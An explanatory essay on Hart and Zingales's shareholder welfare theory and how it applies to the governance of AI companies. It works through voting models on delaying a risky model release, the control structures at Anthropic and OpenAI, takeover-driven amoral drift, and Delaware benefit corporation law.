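# Hart and Zingales's Shareholder Welfare Theory and the Governance of AI Companies

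## What Hart and Zingales argue

Shareholder welfare theory is an economic account of what a company should aim at. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that a company may give up profit on its shareholders' behalf to avoid harming other people, when the shareholders themselves would accept less money in return for less harm. Oliver Hart is a Nobel laureate in economics at Harvard, and Luigi Zingales teaches finance at the University of Chicago. In their title, market value means what a company's shares are worth, and shareholder welfare means how well the company serves everything its shareholders care about, including money and ethical concerns. Hart told the online publication ProMarket that shareholders are "ordinary people who care about money, but also about other things".

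The paper does not discuss AI, and its examples are mostly about pollution and guns, but the companies that build advanced AI have since become an obvious test of its argument. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both profess a public mission and need investors' money. In *Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI*, Zingales (2024) warned that a single-minded focus on profit can be dangerous because of externalities, the harms or benefits a transaction causes for people outside it. A year later he and Hart signed *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit parent. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, applies their term "amoral drift" to OpenAI. The term describes the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments even when most shareholders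 favour them.

### Friedman's answer

The theory began as a correction to an argument by the economist Milton Friedman. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive works for the owners and must run the business "in accordance with their desires", which he thought would generally be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interest warrants, the money comes from stockholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Friedman argued that the executive is then in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a government's job, without having been elected to do it. He added that skill at running a company does not make someone an expert on inflation or poverty, and that owners who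 want to support a cause can do so with their own money.

Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a cause, since the money is the proprietor's own. He also allowed that a group might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, in which case the manager's job is to provide the service. But he objected to stockholders who press their company to be more responsible, because he thought they were trying to make other stockholders contribute against their will. This objection matters because the remedy Hart and Zingales propose is a shareholder vote.

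Hart and Zingales reply in *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) that no outcome is neutral. They use the example of the chemical company DuPont and its plastic waste. If the shareholders who object to the waste get their way, the others bear a kind of tax through lost profit, but if the objectors lose, they bear a tax themselves through waste they would have paid to prevent.

Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, describe the theory as a revision of Friedman's account. Hart and Zingales still agree with Friedman that managers should serve the owners. They also agree that managers should pursue market value, provided that any harm the company causes is separable, meaning that shareholders could undo it with their own money as cheaply as the company could avoid it, or that government has already dealt with the harm through taxes and regulation. They think both conditions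 usually fail.

### When a harm is separable

Friedman's argument is strongest for corporate charity. As Zingales wrote in a 2020 essay for ProMarket, a dollar donated by Microsoft does as much good as a dollar he donates himself. So Microsoft may as well pay the dollar out to its shareholders and let each of them choose a cause, or none.

Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines, which killers have used in mass shootings. A shareholder troubled by the shootings could donate their share of the profit to a gun-control campaign. But that may well prevent less harm than Walmart could by not selling the magazines, and in that case Hart and Zingales see no reason why the shareholder should prefer the profit. They also ask why a consumer who would spend $100 to reduce pollution by $120 would not want a company they partly own to do the same. Zingales (2019)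 summarized the argument in a lecture that shares the paper's title, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, by saying that it is cheaper not to pollute than to pollute and clean up.

For Friedman's division of labour to work in general, individuals would need to be able to reverse whatever the company has done, at the same cost and on any scale. But drilling for oil has no obvious reverse. Individuals can't solve this problem by cooperating either. A group of citizens could in principle pay DuPont to produce less plastic waste, but each would prefer that the others paid, whereas if DuPont changes its process, every shareholder automatically bears a proportionate share of the cost.

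In their 2022 article, Hart and Zingales recast separability as a matter of comparative advantage. A company has an advantage over its shareholders when it controls a technology whose effects shareholders can't easily reverse, when it has enough market power to move a price, or when it has political influence that scattered individuals lack. They also note that individuals give too little to charity because each donor ignores the benefit that other people get from a gift, so a vote that bound every shareholder to give might do better. They still see a justification for keeping pure charity off the ballot, because a founder can set up a separate foundation that works at least as well.

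If government taxed companies for the full damage they cause, the most profitable choice would also be the right one. Hart and Zingales doubt that politics delivers such taxes. Some duties are hard to write into a regulation (they mention treating workers with dignity), and the US Supreme Court has largely prevented legislators from regulating some subjects, including gun ownership and corporate political spending. Zingales's essay in ProMarket describes a case of failed regulation from his research with Roy Shapira. In 1984 DuPont decided to dump toxic waste in the Ohio River, and it got away with it for more than thirty years, partly by capturing its regulators and by hiding how dangerous the substance was.

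### The model

The formal argument is short. A founder sells a company to the public, and afterwards the company takes one of two actions. The clean action brings less profit and does no damage to outsiders. The dirty action brings more profit and does damage, which the model expresses in money. The shareholders themselves suffer none of it; it falls on other people, possibly in other countries. With the numbers that Hart and Zingales use, the choice looks like this:

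| | Profit | Damage to others | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean action | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Dirty action | $150 | $60 | $90 |

Each shareholder has a prosocial weight, λ, a number from 0 to 1 for how much that person counts damage to others in a decision they feel responsible for. A shareholder who owns a fraction α of the company compares the two actions by a "decision payoff". This is a weighted average: the shareholder's portion of the profit gets the weight 1 − λ, and the same portion of profit minus damage gets the weight λ. For the dirty action that gives

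(1 − λ) × α × dirty profit + λ × α × (dirty profit − damage) = α × (dirty profit − λ × damage).

The clean action does no damage, so its decision payoff is simply α × clean profit. The fraction α appears on both sides and cancels, and the shareholder votes clean when

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / damage.

In the example, the threshold is (150 − 100) / 60, or 5/6. For a shareholder who owns 1% of the company and has a λ of 0.9, the clean action is worth $1.00 and the dirty action is worth $1.50 less $0.54, or $0.96, so the shareholder votes for the clean action. With a λ of 0.8, the dirty action is worth $1.02, so the shareholder votes for it instead. This is a demanding test, since a shareholder has to count a dollar of harm to strangers as worth more than 83 cents of profit. But the threshold is the profit given up per dollar of harm prevented, so it falls when prevention costs less.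 If the clean action earned $140, a λ just above 1/6 would be enough.

This argument depends on several assumptions about psychology. One is that shareholders vote as if their own vote decides the outcome, because only then does it make a difference. The model also assumes that people who decide an outcome feel responsible for it, and it relies heavily on that feeling. In Hart and Zingales's example, a person may pick up a wrapper she dropped herself but will walk past one that somebody else dropped.

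Hart and Zingales also assume that shareholders with smaller holdings bear less responsibility for the damage, which is why α multiplies the damage as well as the profit. Without this assumption, someone who owned a millionth of the company would weigh $60 of damage against a personal loss of a small fraction of a cent, and even a very slight concern for others would decide their vote. Hart and Zingales say they scale the damage to stop the social term from overwhelming the financial one for small shareholders. They dropped the scaling in their later work on voting, which greatly changes who votes for the clean option.

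The "final payoff", which is what the shareholder ends up with, is money alone. After voting, the shareholder feels neither pride in the $60 of damage avoided nor guilt about damage done. So a person who would vote against the dirty action will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company, as long as somebody else made the decision. Hart and Zingales wanted to model people who are decent within limits and can hold tobacco or gun shares without feeling troubled. Earlier economists had assumed that ethical investors pay less for the shares of dirty companies. In that case, a company that cared only about its share price would already have a reason to behave somewhat well, which Hart and Zingales find too optimistic.

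The evidence they offer for the split between the two payoffs is suggestive at best. In one experiment, half of the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share their winnings. In another, between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew that a fundraiser might come. People do seem to avoid situations in which they would feel morally obliged to act, but neither experiment involved shareholders or a vote.

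If the majority decides, the outcome depends on the median shareholder, the one in the middle when all of them line up by λ. Imagine five equal shareholders with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.85, 0.9 and 1. Clean wins by three votes to two, although the average weight is only 0.59. Lower the middle figure to 0.8 and dirty wins. Investors who foresee a clean vote will pay only $100 for the whole company, although it would have been worth $150 under a promise to choose dirty. The two goals therefore come apart by $50. (This also takes some of the force out of Friedman's complaint about unwilling contributors. Anyone who buys with the vote in view pays a price that already allows for it. Shareholders who bought in the expectation of maximum profit have a better grievance.)

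The rule also shows when Friedman is right. If the clean action is more profitable, everybody votes for it. If it sacrifices more profit than the damage it prevents, nobody does, because the threshold is then above 1 and λ cannot exceed 1. In the separable case, the threshold is exactly 1. Suppose that "clean" means spending $60 of the company's money to repair $60 of damage, which leaves a profit of $90. The threshold is then 60 / 60. Even a shareholder with a λ of 0.95 votes dirty, since $150 less $57 is $93, which is more than $90, and can make a donation afterwards. Zingales called this a "knife-edge case" in ProMarket, because the threshold drops below 1 if the company has any advantage over its shareholders in preventing the harm. Friedman is also right when the government condition holds. A tax of $60 on the dirty action cuts its profit to $90, and then even a shareholder with a λ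 of zero prefers clean.

### Whose preferences count

Hart and Zingales accept shareholder primacy, the principle that companies should act on behalf of shareholders. Their theory therefore differs from stakeholder governance, which Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) reject and define as the view that corporate leaders should give weight to the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and the environment as well as those of shareholders. In Hart and Zingales's model, the people who suffer the $60 of damage have no vote, and their losses affect the decision only as far as shareholders care about them, which λ measures. If most shareholders had a λ of zero, the company would choose the dirty action even if the damage were $60 million.

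The owners' concerns also don't have to be ones that outsiders would admire. One case in the 2022 article is Danco, the American distributor of an abortion pill. Shareholders who oppose abortion might want such a company to sell less of it and earn less, and under the theory their wishes count as much as those of shareholders who want less plastic waste.

Hart and Zingales adopt the usual argument for counting only owners, which is that shareholders are the most exposed of the people who deal with a company. Shareholders receive whatever is left after everyone else is paid, while workers and creditors have contracts, and workers and customers can leave. This is a reasonable case for ranking shareholders above a company's trading partners, but a much weaker one for leaving out a family that lives downstream from a factory. The family has no contract with the company and can't easily move.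 The theory relies on the owners' consciences, or on the state, to protect such people.

Zingales has recognised the difficulty for the most powerful firms. In his ProMarket essay he wrote that he and Hart would require the boards of monopolies, and of firms too big to regulate, to maximize the welfare of society as a whole. He gave Google and the asset manager BlackRock as examples. Directors of such firms would owe a legal duty to society as well as to shareholders, and would be personally liable if the company polluted inefficiently, influenced legislation or abused its monopoly. This is a large exception, because shareholder welfare is no longer the goal for the companies it covers.

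### When owners disagree

Hart and Zingales treat disagreement among shareholders as the most serious of the objections to shareholder voting that they discuss in their 2017 paper. Shareholders all want more money, but they may agree about little else. With three or more options, a majority can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a group ranking and also satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The model avoids this problem because it has only two actions, whereas a real board deciding how strict a policy to adopt usually has many.

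Hart and Zingales concede that market value may be the second-best goal if shareholders' social preferences differ enough. "We cannot rule this out," they write. But they argue that nobody has produced evidence for this, and that shareholder welfare should replace market value as the objective until somebody does.

This is a claim about who bears the burden of proof, and Hart and Zingales had no measurement of shareholders' disagreement either. Their supporting arguments came later. Zingales observed in his lecture that even if preferences are hard to add up, it isn't obvious that they should all get zero weight. In ProMarket he added that Arrow's theorem has not led anyone to give up political democracy. But shareholders can fall back on the share price as a common measure, which voters in a country lack, and this is why Friedman's rule is so convenient. By 2022 Hart and Zingales were describing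 voting as "a reasonable second-best alternative" when shareholders dispute the facts or what should count as a harm. Zingales said in ProMarket that whether the benefits of shareholder democracy outweigh its drawbacks is "still open for debate".

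## Whether the owners of AI companies would vote for safety

Suppose an AI company has finished a powerful new model and can either release it now or hold it back for several months of safety work. In Hart and Zingales's terms, delay is the clean action and immediate release is the dirty one. If the harm were separable, shareholders would not need to vote, since those who were worried could use their dividends to repair the damage.

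Shareholders could use their dividends to buy some protection, for example by paying for research on defences against cyberattacks. But they could not use the money to recall a model that people have already copied, or to reverse an attack carried out with its help. Only the developer can withhold the model, so this is a clear case of what Hart and Zingales called comparative advantage in their 2022 article. A grant from an AI company to a university safety laboratory, by contrast, is close to ordinary corporate charity.

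### An illustrative vote on delay

The numbers here are invented. Delay costs the company $10 billion of profit. Release brings some chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage to other people, and delay removes that chance. The model's voting rule compares the profit given up with the damage prevented, so the natural extension is to use expected damage, which is the damage multiplied by its probability. (This treats a small chance of an enormous loss as no worse than a certain loss of the average amount. Many people would think it worse, which would favour delay.)

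| Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | λ needed to vote for delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | above 0.01 |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | above 0.1 |
| 0.02% | $20 billion | above 0.5 |
| 0.005% | $5 billion | no λ is enough |

If the chance is 0.1%, a shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to strangers as worth slightly more than ten cents of profit votes for delay. If it is 0.005%, even a shareholder who cares about strangers as much as profit votes for release, because the delay costs more than it is expected to save. Two shareholders with a λ of 0.5 will vote differently if one believes the chance is 0.1% and the other believes it is 0.01%.

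The vote is likely to depend more on shareholders' beliefs about risk than on their values, because λ can't go above 1, whereas estimates of the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened can easily differ by a factor of twenty or more. Values still matter in some cases. Someone with a λ of zero votes for release at any probability, and if all shareholders put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, the result would depend on whether the median λ was above 0.1.

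Beliefs matter even more in the 2022 version of the model. A shareholder counts her own financial loss in full and applies λ to the net effect on everybody else, including her fellow shareholders' lost profit. Hart and Zingales give the example of the retailer Costco, which could stop raising chickens with antibiotics at a cost of 120 and a public health benefit of 180. With three equal owners, each loses 40. Everybody else gains 180 less the 80 that the other two owners lose, so an owner votes to stop if λ is above 40/100, or 2/5. With a hundred equal owners, each loses only 1.2 and the threshold falls to about 0.02. Under the 2017 rule, the threshold would be 120/180, or 2/3, however many owners there were.

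In the AI example, someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $10,000 from the delay. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, everybody else would gain about $90 billion, so a λ of little more than one ten-millionth is enough to make that shareholder vote for the delay. At 0.005%, everybody else would lose on balance, and again no λ is enough. Among small shareholders who have any concern for others, the vote depends on whether the chance is above 0.01%, where expected damage equals the cost of delay.

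*Exit vs. Voice* (2022), which Hart and Zingales wrote with the economist Eleonora Broccardo, compares trying to change a company from within, chiefly by voting ("voice"), with selling its shares or boycotting it ("exit"). Its general result is that, as shareholdings shrink towards zero, every shareholder with a positive λ votes for the clean action exactly when its benefit to society exceeds its cost. A vote therefore produces the efficient outcome if a majority of shareholders are socially responsible and hold small stakes. Exit looks weaker because, as Hart and Zingales argued in their 2017 paper, less scrupulous investors buy when ethical ones sell, and the price returns to roughly where it was. If the price did stay low, the company would end up owned by the people who care least about the harm.

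This result is encouraging for anyone who wants owners to restrain a company, but it depends on shareholders knowing the size of the harm. If most of them believe the chance of catastrophe is 0.005% when it is 0.1%, they will vote for release with a clear conscience.

### Preference and expertise

Hart and Zingales defended voting in 2017 partly by arguing that questions such as whether Walmart should sell high-capacity magazines are "a matter of individual preference, not of managerial expertise". Shareholders know what the magazines do, and they disagree about how much to care. Deciding whether to delay an AI model is different because shareholders could agree completely about how bad a catastrophe would be and still have no idea whether the model makes one likely. The best evidence is in test results that the company holds and few outsiders could interpret.

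The same problem affects one of Hart and Zingales's safeguards. They suggest that by-laws could stop managers from spending company money on campaigns before a vote. That makes sense for a vote about guns, if managers' opinions on guns deserve no more weight than anyone else's. But in a vote on an AI model, the same rule could silence the people who know most about the danger, though they may also have the most to gain from a release.

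By 2022 Hart and Zingales had accepted that voting is only second-best when shareholders dispute the facts. To get around this, shareholders could vote on a general policy, such as the highest chance of catastrophe they are willing to accept, and leave the estimate for each model to experts. They would then be voting on a preference, but the policy would only be as good as the estimates, and the experts would need some independence from managers who want to release the model.

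### Shareholders who would suffer themselves

The example so far assumes that all the damage falls on other people. Hart and Zingales chose this assumption over a more standard model, in which damage lowers everyone's payoff, including the shareholders', because it seemed too strong to assume that a person is affected by every externality in the economy. Their choice is reasonable for pollution in a distant country, but the standard model fits a global catastrophe better. Under that model, a shareholder doesn't need any ethical concern to vote for delay.

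Whether a purely selfish shareholder would vote for delay depends on the size of their holding. If the $100 trillion of damage fell evenly on eight billion people, each would lose $12,500, and a 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of $12.50. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation at its stock market listing as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a purely selfish shareholder would vote for delay only if they held less than about $1,900 of stock, because anyone with more would lose over $12.50 of profit.

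The calculation changes when shareholders count their own risk of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed would accept the delay with a holding of up to $1.5 million. At the implied value of $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the $100 trillion in the example represents something far short of human extinction. A founder with 1% of the company would lose $100 million from the delay and might still prefer release out of self-interest. A fund manager who votes on behalf of thousands of savers and considers only their financial returns will not take their survival into account.

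### Diversified investors and Delaware law

Another selfish reason for caution is financial. Most large investors hold shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, and a disaster that one company causes can reduce the value of the rest. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, an index fund that owns the same fraction of every listed company gains from the $10 billion delay if the catastrophe would reduce the total value of the other companies by more than $10 trillion. But such a fund would ignore any harm that didn't affect share prices, and it might even want an earlier release if it expected the model to raise profits at other companies it owns.

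Another drawback is that investors who own a whole industry can profit when its companies compete less. Hart and Zingales cite research that found shared ownership of US airlines raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%, although other economists dispute this.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls the company, along with its other directors and its former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. McRitchie argued that directors owe duties to stockholders, that sensible stockholders diversify, and that directors must therefore manage the company in the way that is best for the whole economy. He cited leaked internal documents to argue that Meta had put user engagement ahead of safety, including the mental health of teenage girls. Institutional investors, which are mostly diversified, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Zuckerberg and the other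 directors had much of their wealth in Meta, which McRitchie said gave them a conflict of interest.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important US company cases, dismissed the claim. Judge Laster held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. He thought earlier Delaware decisions had not stated this because it was so basic. He remarked that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", and doubted that a different duty would work better, since courts would have to judge whether a company's decisions had harmed the whole economy. But he added that founders who want such a duty can write it into a company's certificate of incorporation.

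Directors also have more freedom than the ruling's language suggests. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the case, agrees that no court can force a board to serve diversified investors but argues that a board may choose to consider their interests. Boards already do this in ordinary business, for instance when they avoid expanding into unrelated industries because shareholders can diversify for themselves. So the directors of an AI company could probably delay a dangerous model partly to protect their shareholders' other investments, but shareholders relying on McRitchie's theory couldn't successfully sue them for refusing to delay it.

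### Who holds the votes

The theory relies on a median shareholder, who has little power at the leading AI companies. Lichtenberg reports from Anthropic's final prospectus that Amazon would own 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%. None of those shares carry a vote, and the seven co-founders keep control through a special share. According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), OpenAI's largest owners are Microsoft, with 27%, and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, with 26%. Only the Foundation appoints the board. At the time of McRitchie's case, Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes at Meta with 13.6% of the shares.

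The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual shareholder because it has a public mission, but like any other owner it would lose money if OpenAI put caution ahead of profit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million. If OpenAI gave up $10 billion of profit to delay a model, the Foundation's 26% share of the loss would be $2.6 billion, more than sixty times those grants. Its charitable work can therefore conflict with its duty to restrain the company, though it might still vote for the delay.

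Ordinary savers are even further removed. Someone with an index fund may own a little of Amazon and, through it, a little of Anthropic. To affect Anthropic, her views would have to influence the fund manager and then Amazon's board, and even then Amazon has no vote at Anthropic.

Fund managers are a serious obstacle even at companies where votes count equally. Households held about 80% of publicly traded shares when Friedman wrote in 1970. In 2017, Hart and Zingales put the figure at 27%, with institutions holding 60%. Almost all institutions have assumed they must vote for whatever makes the most money. Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, said in 2016 that "We only have one responsibility as investors: to maximize return." US pension law encourages this view, since the Supreme Court in 2014 interpreted the "benefits" that pension managers must provide as financial.

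### How investors have voted

Hart and Zingales open their 2022 article with votes from the previous year that they think the pursuit of market value can't easily explain:

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Support in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wendy's | Evidence that its supplier code protects workers' rights | 95% |
| DuPont | Disclosure of plastic released into the environment | 81% |
| ExxonMobil | A report on whether its lobbying fits the Paris climate goal | 64% |
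| Duke Energy | Disclosure of political contributions | 52% |

These large majorities are weak evidence that shareholders would give up $10 billion. All four proposals were requests for information, which costs little to provide, and an investor who cares only about money may want to know about a company's pollution or its lobbying. There is also a tension in how Hart and Zingales use these votes, because if institutions cast most of them and almost always vote for value, the majorities may show only that fund managers thought disclosure was good for the share price.

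Companies whose owners are in charge provide better evidence of a willingness to pay. Hart and Zingales cite research which found that privately held California wine producers served their main owners' wishes and not only profit, and a separate comparison which found that private companies curb pollution more than public ones do. Both findings are consistent with people giving up some profit for other aims when the decision is clearly theirs, but neither measures how much they would give up to prevent an unlikely disaster.

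### Putting the vote into practice

Hart and Zingales describe three ways to bring savers' own preferences into company votes. First, a fund can pass its votes down to its investors, as BlackRock had begun to do for large clients. Individuals can't study thousands of ballots, but they could pick from ready-made voting guidelines. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, already sold six specialist sets, including one for Catholic investors and one on climate. Second, a fund could poll its investors and vote according to the result. Third, it could announce a voting policy in advance and let savers choose between funds. Vanguard, for example, could offer a "light green" fund that supports proposals to cut carbon emissions at a cost of up to $100 a ton, and a "dark green" one with a limit of $200.

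The green funds are an attractive template for AI because they separate the saver's preference, which is the price, from the technical question of how much a proposal would achieve. But they depend on the ton of carbon dioxide, a unit that people can measure and compare across companies, and catastrophic risk from AI has no such unit. A "cautious AI" fund would have to rely on somebody's estimate of how dangerous each model is, and savers might find it harder to decide whose estimate to trust than to choose a price.

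A proposal also has to reach the ballot. Under the federal rule that Hart and Zingales described in 2022, a shareholder can submit one after holding $25,000 of a company's stock for a year, or $2,000 for three years. The company can exclude it if it concerns "ordinary business", such as which products to sell. Walmart used this exception to block the proposal about guns, and a proposal to delay a particular AI model looks vulnerable to it too. A request for a report on catastrophic risks would probably have a better chance. Hart and Zingales would prefer a rule that allows proposals only where the company has a comparative advantage, which would allow the proposal to delay the model.

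Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, whether it would object. Among large companies between 2010 and 2019, managers tried to exclude 39% of social and environmental proposals and succeeded about half the time. According to The Daily Signal's *The Great Corporate Governance Realignment* (2026), a commentary hostile to social campaigns by investors, the SEC announced on 17 November 2025 that it would no longer give this guidance, and that it would not object if a company claimed a reasonable basis for an exclusion. This gives managers more control over which proposals shareholders vote on.

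Even a proposal that passes is usually only advisory. Hart and Zingales would like votes to be binding eventually, but accept a transitional period in which managers learn what shareholders want and then make the final decision. At a company like Meta, the founder can defeat a proposal anyway. Meta's board opposed four proposals on social harms in 2022, including one for a report on how the company's pursuit of profit might threaten diversified shareholders.

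### Political opposition

Hart and Zingales turn to shareholders largely because they doubt that government will deal with externalities. In *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (2026), Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues that this reasoning overlooks why government has failed. He examines the campaign by BlackRock and other large investors to make companies act on climate change and social justice, which made some progress in the 2010s and collapsed in the 2020s. Roe argues that it collapsed because the groups that had blocked legislation turned on the investors once the campaign began to succeed. The oil companies and drivers who had prevented a carbon tax had no reason to accept similar limits from shareholders. Texas and other states moved against BlackRock, which retreated from supporting environmental and social causes.

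Roe distinguishes a government that can't act from one whose voters or interest groups don't want it to. Private pressure has a reasonable chance when the legislature is gridlocked, but if the obstacle is opposition, shareholders will face the same opponents. He also rejects the simple explanation that the campaign depended on who was president, since it grew under a president whose party opposed it and failed under one whose party supported it.

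Roe's evidence is about climate and social issues, so how far his argument applies to AI depends on why governments have not imposed stricter safety rules. If legislators are slow or confused, investors could partly make up for the missing rules. If legislators are holding back because they want faster AI development, a successful shareholder campaign for delay would probably provoke them. Roe suggests that campaigners might have kept more of their gains by seeking modest changes that attracted less attention. Founders who control their company can delay a model without a public campaign, but the company still operates under the same political system.

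## How founders protect a safety mission when they sell shares

A founder who owns a whole company can choose the clean action, but once she sells shares, the choice depends on other investors. In Hart and Zingales's model, takeovers cause amoral drift, the tendency of public companies to move towards the dirty action.

### How a takeover turns a clean company dirty

In their example, the company is worth $100 if investors expect it to act cleanly and $150 if they expect the opposite. Suppose they expect clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy shares at a price that values the whole company at $120, and he promises to pay even if too few shareholders accept to give him control. He adds that if he does win a majority, he will force out everyone who refused at a lower price, equivalent to $110. (These two prices are illustrative.) A shareholder with 1% of the company faces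 this choice:

| | If the bid succeeds | If the bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She sells | $1.20 | $1.20, and she can buy her stake back for $1.00 |
| She refuses | $1.10 | A stake worth $1.00 |

She makes more money by selling in either case. Even if she has a λ of 0.9 and would vote for the clean action, her concern about the damage does little to stop her from selling. She votes as if her vote will decide the outcome, but selling earns her extra money whether or not her sale decides anything. If she were sure her sale would be decisive, she would count her portion of the damage as a cost of 54 cents. If the chance is one in a hundred, that cost falls to about half a cent. She sells, the other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder pays $120 for a company that will earn him $150.

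The bid is less certain to succeed if the bidder will buy shares only when he gets a majority. Shareholders will sell if they expect such a bid to succeed and keep their shares if they expect it to fail, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

Nobody has a matching reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up. Its shareholders won't accept less than $150, because US law prevents a bidder from later forcing them out for less than the pre-bid price. The buyer would therefore pay $150 for a company that is worth $100 once it is clean. In the model, she gets no lasting satisfaction from preventing $60 of damage, and each ethical investor would rather somebody else took the $50 loss.

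This asymmetry depends on what the model assumes about people's motives. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that an earlier model by David Baron, in which people enjoy doing good, predicts that ethical bidders will buy dirty companies. They also consider an investor who feels as guilty about harm she fails to stop as about harm she causes. She might bid for the company to stop the harm, but only if she already owned a large part of it, because they scale her guilt to her stake. In the $150 example, she would need more than five-sixths of the shares even with a λ of 1. She would need a smaller stake if the harm were larger relative to the profit. If a delay costs an AI company $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected damage, an investor with a λ of 0.5 would need just over 20%. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $300 billion.

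### Why the effect is weaker now

Hart and Zingales say the United States no longer has an unrestricted takeover market. Delaware's courts have made it difficult, if not impossible, to force out holdouts at a price well below the original bid. If the shareholder in the example would get $1.20 even after refusing, she has much less reason to sell to a bidder whose plans she dislikes.

The other obstacle to a takeover is the poison pill, a plan that lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a bidder's holding passes a set limit. A bidder facing a pill usually has to win a shareholder vote to replace the board before buying the company, and shareholders who favour the clean action can vote against the bidder. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also need other shareholders' votes.

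The rest of the drift comes largely from what directors and fund managers believe about their duties. Martin Shkreli, then head of the drug company Turing, raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold and said that Delaware law obliged him to maximize his shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have justified a lower price by pointing to the damage the increase would do to Turing's reputation. But a fund manager who shares Shkreli's view of the law may support an activist whom most of the fund's savers would oppose.

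Directors have less freedom when somebody offers to buy the company at a high price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Gadinis argues that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum.

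### The founder's options

A founder who prefers the dirty action can easily secure it by leaving the company open to takeovers or by giving it so much debt that managers have to pursue profit. Hart and Zingales find that securing the clean action is much harder, and they consider several ways to do it.

A founder could stagger the board, so that only some directors face election each year and a bidder needs more than one election to win control. Or she could create two classes of shares and keep most of the votes while selling most of the financial stake, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. Hart and Zingales warn that dual-class companies have their own governance problems, citing a fight for control at the media company Viacom. Dual-class shares also keep the founder in control whatever her goals are, so they protect a safety mission only while she supports it.

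A charter could specify the clean action in advance. For an AI company, that would mean describing today which future models are too dangerous to release. Hart and Zingales consider a complete charter infeasible, and they doubt that courts would uphold one if enough later shareholders wanted to change it. A general mission statement is easier to write, and courts could in principle hold directors to it. Shareholders of a company with an environmental mission, for example, could sue a board that cared too much about profit. But courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, and Hart and Zingales expect a suit over a mission to be even harder to win. They have the same doubt about benefit corporations, whose legal purpose includes social benefit as well as profit.

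The founder could instead appoint like-minded directors who choose their own successors. Charitable foundations work this way, and Hart and Zingales think these foundations mostly stay faithful to their founders, with the Ford Foundation as an exception. But a foundation mainly decides whom to give money to, which is largely a matter of taste. A business also needs competent managers, and a board that nobody can remove may keep bad ones. Hart and Zingales call it "an interesting combination" when a charitable foundation owns a large block of a company's shares, as with the brewer Carlsberg.

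Hart and Zingales prefer shareholder voting, with a board that must put major policy questions to the owners. Unlike takeovers, votes have no built-in bias towards the "dirty" action, the one that is more profitable but socially harmful. But the founder has to trust the median shareholder to share her concerns, and she has good reason not to if she fears that future investors will underestimate a catastrophic risk.

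### What benefit corporation law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This form allows a board to pursue all three at once (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). If Twitter had been a benefit corporation, its directors could have considered who would control the platform as well as the sale price.

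The law protects directors much more than it protects the public. A court will accept how directors strike the balance if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, because directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough.

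A shareholder could probably get a case against Anthropic into court but would struggle to win it, whether they thought the company was too cautious or reckless. In practice, the law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't force them to. Since 2020, Delaware has also let a company drop its benefit status by an ordinary majority vote of shareholders on a proposal from the board, unless the charter requires more.

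### OpenAI's 2025 structure

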